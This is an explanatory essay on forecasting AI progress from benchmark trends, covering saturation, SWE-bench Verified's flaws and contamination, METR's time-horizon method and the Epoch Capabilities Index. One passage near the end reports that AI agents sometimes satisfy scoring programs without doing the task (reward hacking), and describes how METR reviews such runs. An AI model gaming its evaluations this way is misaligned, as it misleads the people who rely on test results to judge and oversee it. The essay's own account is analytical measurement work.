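# Can benchmark trends forecast AI capability? Trend extrapolation, structural change and the gap between test scores and real work

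## What does it mean to project AI progress from benchmarks?

Projecting AI progress from benchmarks means fitting a curve to past AI systems' scores on standard tests and extending it to estimate what later systems will be able to do. Forecasters call this trend extrapolation. AI companies do it too. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes metrics for tracking and forecasting how far the company's models can act on their own, as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Whether the method works depends on what the tests measure, whether the curve keeps its shape, and what a given score implies about work outside the test.

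### Scores and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of scoring, that people use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. In older benchmarks, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) answers questions one at a time. Many newer ones test AI agents, which are language models running inside software (a "scaffold") that lets them take a series of actions, such as opening a file, running a command, reading the result and trying again. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of coding tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

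Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traced scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from astronomy to international law. Random guessing scores 25%. The best model scored 43.9% when the exam came out in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. The gains then shrank, with GPT-4o scoring 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 scoring 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

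MMLU had saturated, meaning the best systems scored so high that the test could no longer tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are so close that noise could explain the differences, and are also near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models cluster at a low score, the paper calls it stagnation, because a later generation of models may pull away again.

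Akhtar and colleagues also measured how closely the top models' scores bunch together. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which they label high or very high saturation. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was 43%.

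It is safer to conclude that benchmarks wear out than that half of them already have. The index measures only how closely the top scores bunch together, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. It also treats a test of n items as if it had only √n items, so that a few very large test sets don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 80% on a 500-task benchmark and the fifth-best scores 77%, the index is 0.94, but it would be 0.26, or "low", if all 500 tasks were counted. Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice and found that the ranking of benchmarks barely changes, but only 18% of benchmarks keep the same label.

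When models saturate a valid benchmark by reaching its ceiling, they may simply have mastered the task. Whether or not they have, forecasters can't extend the trend, because scores have no room left to rise. A harder replacement starts again near the bottom, on its own scale. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a replacement for MMLU co-written by MMLU's lead author, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026, but nobody knows how many points on one exam equal a point on the other. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* concluded that one cannot forecast the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2035, because nobody has yet built tests hard enough to challenge them.

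METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to get around this by placing easy and hard tasks on a single scale, the time people need to complete them (the "time horizon"). But that scale also needs hard tasks. In March, METR (2026) wrote that its task suite was saturating and that its results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

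### The three steps of a forecast

To project AI progress from benchmarks, a forecaster chooses a measure, extends its curve, and names the value at which they expect a particular real-world effect. Most of the debate is about the curve, but the curve alone predicts only future test results. To forecast effects on jobs or research, the forecaster must also explain what a given result would mean outside the test.

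METR's 2025 study of task length openly made the step from test results to real work. It extended an exponential trend in task length and projected that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month, "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks". Second Thoughts complained that many readers dropped this condition and took the study to predict AI capable of replacing most workers within five years.

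Any one of the three steps can fail while the other two hold. The measure can be poor because it covers only the kinds of work AI is strong at, or because it counts answers as correct that no employer would accept. Second Thoughts compared the problem of narrow coverage with manufacturing, where the costs of solar panels and wind turbines both fall as production grows, but at different speeds. A trend in coding may likewise give the wrong speed of progress in other work.

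A poor measure can still support a useful forecast. If a score overstates real performance by the same factor every year, the forecaster can divide by that factor. For example, if performance doubles every six months and the score overstates it fourfold, real performance reaches a given level two doublings, or one year, after the score does.

The rate of improvement can also change. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in development, but warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If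 the estimate is right, forecasts made in late 2025 by extending Anthropic's earlier trend were too low.

A benchmark score can also stop tracking real performance. This happens when test questions leak into training data and raise scores without improving the models' abilities, or when models master the part of a job that the test covers but improve more slowly on the rest.

Structural change is a change in what produces a trend, or in what the trend indicates, that makes the old curve a poor forecast. Anthropic's acceleration, if it is real, would be an example of the first, and leaked test questions are an example of the second. A measure that was always poor, in the same way and to the same degree, does not count as structural change. A forecaster can estimate a constant error from past data and correct for it, but past data can't show a change that hasn't happened yet. A change of rate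 at least shows up in later scores. When the meaning of a score changes, the scores may still look normal, and only evidence from outside the benchmark will reveal the problem.

### One benchmark from 2% to 81%

SWE-bench, a test of programming, went through all of this in little more than two years. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,294 "issues", mostly bug reports and feature requests, for 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The AI system receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, and must write the change. Automated tests that the system never sees then check whether the problem is gone and everything else still works. The score is the percentage of issues for which every test passes. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, scored 1.96%.

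Ten months later OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it. The best score reached 74.9% by about August 2025 and 80.9% by February 2026.

A forecaster who drew a trend line through these points would have been misled at every step. Part of the jump from 2% to 33% came from the change of test, since GPT-4o scored only 16% on the original set. Another part came from scaffolds, which Claude 2 had worked without. A search program selected some files, and Claude 2 wrote its answer from those.

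The best score also began to rise more slowly. Between August 2024 and August 2025 it rose by about 3.5 points a month, a pace that would have brought it to 100% by the spring of 2026. Over the next six months it rose by one point a month.

The apparent slowdown in AI progress on SWE-bench Verified was mostly due to the limits of the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests call a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution fails unless it happens to use that name. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, which limits a system that works only from the information it is given to a score of roughly 84%. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified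 evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an earlier review for the research organisation Epoch AI, had put the share of bad tasks at only 5% to 10%.

Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning recalled a later version of the software, the first to include a setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark had appeared in a model's training data, and it stopped reporting the score. OpenAI had a competitive interest in this conclusion, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history, but it published the transcripts, and its own model was among those that reproduced benchmark material. Epoch AI's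 *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labelled "Flawed".

Brand and Denain argued in June 2025 that saturating the benchmark would be strong evidence that AI can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on its own. They based this on the content of its 500 tasks. An experienced engineer could finish around 90% of them in under an hour, and only three would take more than four hours. Nearly half came from a single project, and 87% were bug fixes. Even a perfect score would not show whether AI could design a system or decide which features to build.

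METR (2026) then tested the modest claim by asking four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 changes written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved 68% of those. Relative to that baseline, the AI systems' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark score. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests.

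METR did not treat this as a hard limit on ability. The systems had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise after a first review, and many of the rejections concerned style and code quality. The trend matters more for forecasting. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, which would mean that the benchmark was becoming less representative of real work. But the estimate is weak. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study shows that the automated score was too high, but not whether the error was constant or growing.

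So the climb from 2% reflected a real change. In 2023 AI could fix almost nothing in a large codebase, and two years later it could fix many small, well-described bugs, a fair share of them well enough to satisfy a maintainer. SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, has longer and more realistic tasks, but it is already nearing saturation. OpenAI later reported that the leading models' scores on the public portion had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

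### Short tests and long work

Most benchmarks compare AI with people on short, self-contained tasks, such as an hour of bug fixing, while the forecasts concern work that people sustain over days or months. This difference is the central difficulty in projecting AI progress from benchmarks, and longer tests only partly remove it.

Benchmarks made of long tasks are expensive to build and hard to score. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long its tasks take, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and Lee doubted that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to make one. A benchmark task also has to be hard to solve but easy to check, as Jimenez and colleagues observed when they chose programming. Work that lasts for months is seldom easy to check, because it depends on other people and other tasks, its goals shift, and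 colleagues may disagree at the end about whether it was done well. Lee pointed out that employers struggle to judge human workers on this kind of work too.

METR's November 2026 update added longer tasks and a few that require judgement. Newsroom America reported the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR had AI models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are limited evidence, but they involve the kind of work that most benchmarks leave out.

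Forecasters disagree about how much all this matters. Some extend the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi sees no clear bottleneck ahead and thinks AI systems that develop their own successors may be less than a year away. Others trust records of actual use over benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing.

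## How are short tests turned into a scale of task length?

METR's plot of time horizons is the best-known chart in this dispute. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The scale uses ordinary units of time, so a four-hour task is 60 times as long as a four-minute one. To place models on this scale, METR times people on tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve. Each step introduces errors that are hard to see in the finished chart.

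### Timing people and running agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method using 170 tasks from three collections, all scored by a program. The first 66 tasks, created for the study, each take a person between one and 30 seconds and consist of a single step, such as picking the shell script (a file of commands) out of four file names. They make it possible to measure models from before 2023, which could do little that takes longer. Another 97 tasks come mostly from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research from RE-Bench. In one nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30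 times faster.

METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the same tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

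METR excludes failed attempts when it measures a task's length, so the length of a hard task reflects only the times of people who completed it. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded, and failures were common on the longer tasks. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates.

Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR set the pass mark at the human level, which for RE-Bench was the average score people reached after seven to nine hours. Kwa and colleagues tested 16 models this way, 12 of them among the most capable of their time. The longer a task took people, the less often the models succeeded, and the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in their success rates. The method depends on this correlation, because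 human time would be useless as a scale if AI systems found tasks hard for reasons unrelated to how long people need.

### From success rates to a horizon

For each AI system METR fits this formula to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and h and b are the values that make the observed successes and failures as likely as possible. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, whatever b is, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, b, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^b, so a slope of 1 means that the odds halve with every doubling. METR gives each task in a family of n close variants a weight of 1/√n to keep large families from dominating the fit.

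The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, set the probability to 0.8. Then 1 + (t/h)^b must equal 1.25, so (t/h)^b is 1/4, and

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/b)

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If b is 1, its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or 3 hours. If b is 0.6, then 1/b is about 1.67, (1/4)^1.67 is about 0.1, and the 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours. The formula gives these success rates for the two cases:

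| Human time for the task | Success rate if b = 1 | Success rate if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% |
| 3 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 20% | 30% |

Both slopes are realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes of roughly 0.8 to 1. Newer models have had flatter curves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first figures for Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope just under 0.6. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

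The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithms. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days. They trusted the doubling time more than any single model's horizon, because errors in the horizons are shared across models. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, the estimated horizon of every model near that level will be too long, but the slope will hardly change. Even a tenfold error in all the horizons would shift the date at which the trend reaches a given task length by only 3.3 doublings, a little under two years at that rate.

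### What a 12-hour horizon means

An AI system with a 12-hour horizon by definition fails half of METR's tasks of that length, and those tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure does not mean that the system can do any job that takes a person 12 hours. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times also come from people who were new to the task, so they are closer to the time a new contractor would need than to the time an employee who knows the project would need.

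A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length often succeeds every time on some tasks of that length and fails every time on others. METR's guide gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, found the same pattern across METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They calculated that if repeated attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a given task should all have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%.

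This limits how far retrying can make up for unreliability. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, eight attempts would produce at least one success 99.6% of the time. But extra attempts gained nothing on the tasks that GPT-5 always failed. A model with a 12-hour time horizon does some 12-hour tasks reliably and never completes others, and an employer cannot tell which are which from their length.

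The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people also mistake it for the time an AI agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work between them.

Many employers would want closer to 99% reliability, and the formula can also be used to calculate a 99% horizon. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is about seven minutes if b is 1, and 20 seconds if b is 0.6. METR doesn't publish such figures. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would be enough to distort the result.

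### A suite that keeps running out

METR has revised the task suite twice because models kept catching up with it. The first revision, Time Horizon 1.1, came in January 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an unsigned web page.

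METR (2026) also moved its tests to new software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some because their developers had withdrawn them, and others because they would have needed a different scaffold or had never been near the frontier. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. The public data are still large, with 41,629 runs for the first suite and 24,008 for the second (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026).

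The larger suite was nearly saturated within weeks, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). That month METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon now stands at 11 hours 59 minutes. As Lee pointed out, this was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit is more than twice the length of anything Opus 4.6 attempted. To find where a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

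In March METR had also corrected a mistake in the fitting. Its software had penalised large values of b, a common way to stop a fitted curve from following noise too closely, and this made every curve flatter than the data warranted. A strong model usually succeeds on most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. METR explained in a note that month that removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

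The second revision, in November 2026, added tasks far longer than any in the original suite and the more open-ended tasks that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used to test judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information, a technology news outlet. In those figures, the task length for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about one working week for a person, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The table compares that figure with earlier ones. The estimates come from different versions of the suite, so small differences between rows mean little.

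| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

A working week is about 40 hours, which is more than three times the central estimate for Opus 4.6 but still inside that model's interval. From those two numbers alone, it would be hard to rule out that the models are equally capable. The evidence for continued growth comes from the whole series of estimates and from longer tasks, which can measure differences between strong models that the old suite could not.

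Doubling times are comparable only if they cover the same years, and the accounts by Faisal and Newsroom America give neither a period nor an interval for the 3.6-month doubling time (about 110 days). That pace is nearly twice as fast as the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues reported for the years from 2019. The difference is smaller against the 143 days they found for 2024 models alone, and smaller still against the four months that Newsroom America gives for the earlier chart.

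The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of years. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, half of what their own tasks gave for 2024 models. They suspected that the benchmark's time labels caused the difference. These labels estimate how long an engineer who knows the code would need, and may be especially low for the easier issues. If so, the labeled times span too wide a range, and the same improvement in AI counts as more doublings.

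### Rough times, few long tasks and cheating

Even METR's own task lengths are rough. METR compared people's times on the same tasks and estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The factor is four for researchers' estimates, so a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Such estimates supplied about an eighth of the task lengths in the original suite and, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% in Time Horizon 1.1.

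These errors overstate the length of tasks the strongest models can complete, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times came out too high by chance. METR tried to measure the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the 50% horizons of the leading models should be about 30% shorter, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which capped task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

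In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the people METR timed were an exceedingly small and biased sample of its peers, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The sampling complaint is fair, but if the testers were too fast or too slow by the same factor on every task, the doubling time would not change. The bias would distort the trend only if it differed between short and long tasks.

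The shape of the curve can also distort the estimates. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and because such failures are highly improbable under the formula, fitting it to them flattens the whole curve. METR demonstrated the effect by changing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although the new results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. When METR used other reasonable curves, it found 50% horizons up to 35% lower for recent models and 80% horizons up to twice as long. The low 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 may therefore be partly due to the formula.

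METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of this, often changing estimates by a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate. METR interprets the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can change the estimate for a model near the top of the suite's range.

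An agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspect runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Their decisions can greatly affect a strong model's horizon. Suppose an agent passes half its runs on 16-hour tasks, but a fifth of those passes involved cheating. If reviewers accept all the passes, the agent's horizon is 16 hours. If they count the cheating runs as failures, its success rate at that length falls to 40%, and with a slope of 0.6 its horizon falls to about 8 hours. If they exclude those runs, the horizon is about 11 hours.

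Most of these errors have only a small effect on forecasts. If a horizon should be 30% shorter, it is about half a doubling too long, which is about two months of progress at the recent pace. But METR's corrections mostly affect the newest models, so they also make the trend slightly less steep, and six doublings in two years would become five and a half.

### Equal multiples, unequal steps

The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 therefore looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that it fails in the middle of the range.

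They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others but never fell. In the fuller of their two versions, each task has its own difficulty, which they infer from which AI models solved it. A task that only the strongest models solve counts as hard, however long it takes a person. The relationship between these difficulties and human times was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a typical 3-minute one, so a model that could do the 3-minute task was already close to doing the 25-minute one. Going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks took a much larger improvement.

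To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their versions did better on average than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from models in the flat region, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those models' horizons moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

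Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. They also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's straight-line fit seems to have tracked general ability on the suite fairly well but converted it into minutes incorrectly in places. Nguyen and Fithian object that if difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the logarithm of human time, the quantity on the chart isn't really a time horizon.

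The labels matter most in forecasts of long work, since a forecaster wants to know when AI will do tasks that take a month. The near-straight relationship between human time and difficulty may not continue beyond 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian's data end. If difficulty levels off again for longer tasks, a small gain in ability could extend the horizon from days to weeks. If it rises more steeply, models could improve a great deal while the horizon barely changes. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the curve that converts human time into difficulty alongside the horizons, particularly when a benchmark adds longer tasks, as METR's did the following month.

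## Which curve fits the past, and can the data tell?

Extending METR's trend to month-long tasks assumes that the line will stay straight, and the main reason to expect this is that it has been straight for years. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which disputes the trend, reports that steady exponential growth explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the leading models' horizons in METR's 2025 study. METR also tried linear growth and hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a definite date, and both fitted the data much worse.

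The pace of growth doesn't depend much on how METR timed people, either. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final chart. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger people. The times for long tasks would then be too short relative to the rest, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

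Time horizons on SWE-bench Verified also grew exponentially, though about twice as fast as on METR's own tasks. A broader check requires putting many benchmarks on a common scale.

### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI publishes such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has one level of capability, C, that each benchmark has one level of difficulty, D, and that the model's score depends on the gap between them:

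score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, is large when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes models from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all.

Two models that share only one test can link three tests together. Suppose α is 1 for every test. Model A scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a medium one, so the medium test is 3.6 units above the easy one. Model B never took the easy test, but it scores 60% on the medium test and 5% on a hard one. Model B is therefore 1.8 units above model A, and the hard test is 3.4 units above the medium one. The formula predicts that model A would score about 1% on the hard test, which it never took.

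Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that predicted scores closest to the actual ones. The scale has no natural zero, so they set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ECI applies the same approach to newer data, in different units.

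The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The method doesn't force this rise to be smooth, because it doesn't use models' release dates or the computing power behind them.

A single number hides differences between models. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. The index also shares the faults of its benchmarks, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are often unrealistic. Its difficulty estimates for the newest tests are uncertain and probably too high, because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

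To turn capability into task length, Ho and colleagues compared their results with METR's horizons for models that have both. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and the best-fitting relationship was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

A steady rise in capability therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year, doubling about every four months. This pace, which comes from a set of mostly different tests, is close to METR's own for recent years.

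Ho and colleagues then extended the line to October 2028. They projected a capability of about 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These weeks must be 168 hours long, because the formula reproduces the two ends of the interval only at that length. The interval therefore runs from about 440 to 5,000 hours of human work, or 11 to 125 working weeks of 40 hours. The central figure fits less well. A capability of 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours, which is close to a full working year but only 11 weeks of 168 hours instead of 17.

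The projection also extends the formula far beyond its data. In 2025 the longest horizons were a few hours, so nobody could check whether the same relationship would hold at a thousand hours.

### The bend in 2024

Past capability growth hasn't followed a perfectly straight line. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight segments to the leading models, and the best fit had them meet in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards. Kwa and colleagues had seen a similar change in METR's time horizons, from doubling every seven months to every four.

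On its own, the break in the index would be weak evidence of acceleration. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. The agreement with METR's results strengthens the evidence because the two analyses use different tests. But they cover largely the same models, so a lucky run of strong releases in 2024 would affect both results.

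Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They deliberately chose the worst moment to forecast from, just as OpenAI introduced o1, the first "reasoning model", which is a model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model.

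Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, ran a similar test on METR's horizons. They fitted the trend to leading models from before February 2025 and compared it with the eight that followed. All eight beat the prediction, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times as long as predicted. This miss looks much larger than "slightly" partly because the scale is different. By the formula above, a horizon 3.6 times as long corresponds to 0.35 units of capability, or less than eight months of progress at the average rate.

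The public data are ambiguous about whether growth sped up again in late 2025. Lee thought in April 2026 that the jump to Opus 4.6 could be a statistical artifact, given the width of METR's interval. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's estimate. The difference is modest, and the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods.

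METR estimates a larger change, with Anthropic's pace roughly doubling. On the company's own index, progress has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and METR got the higher one by adding models that the company had not released. Those models also affect the shape of the curve. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't refit the curve to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

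### Why an early sigmoid looks exponential

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve. It begins as exponential growth, slows down and levels off at a ceiling. At any moment its percentage growth rate is the starting rate multiplied by (1 − h/K), where h is the current value and K is the ceiling. For a horizon that starts out doubling every four months, this gives:

| Horizon as a share of its ceiling | Doubling time at the current rate |
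|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 8 months |
| 80% | 20 months |

Almost all of a sigmoid's slowdown comes late. At 10% of its ceiling, a sigmoid is only 10% below the exponential curve it started on, while METR's intervals for strong models often extend by a factor of two in each direction. A model with a 16-hour horizon could be on a sigmoid with a ceiling of 160 hours, and the record so far would look nearly the same as under unlimited growth. Yet the exponential would pass a 167-hour work-month within 14 months, while the sigmoid would never reach it.

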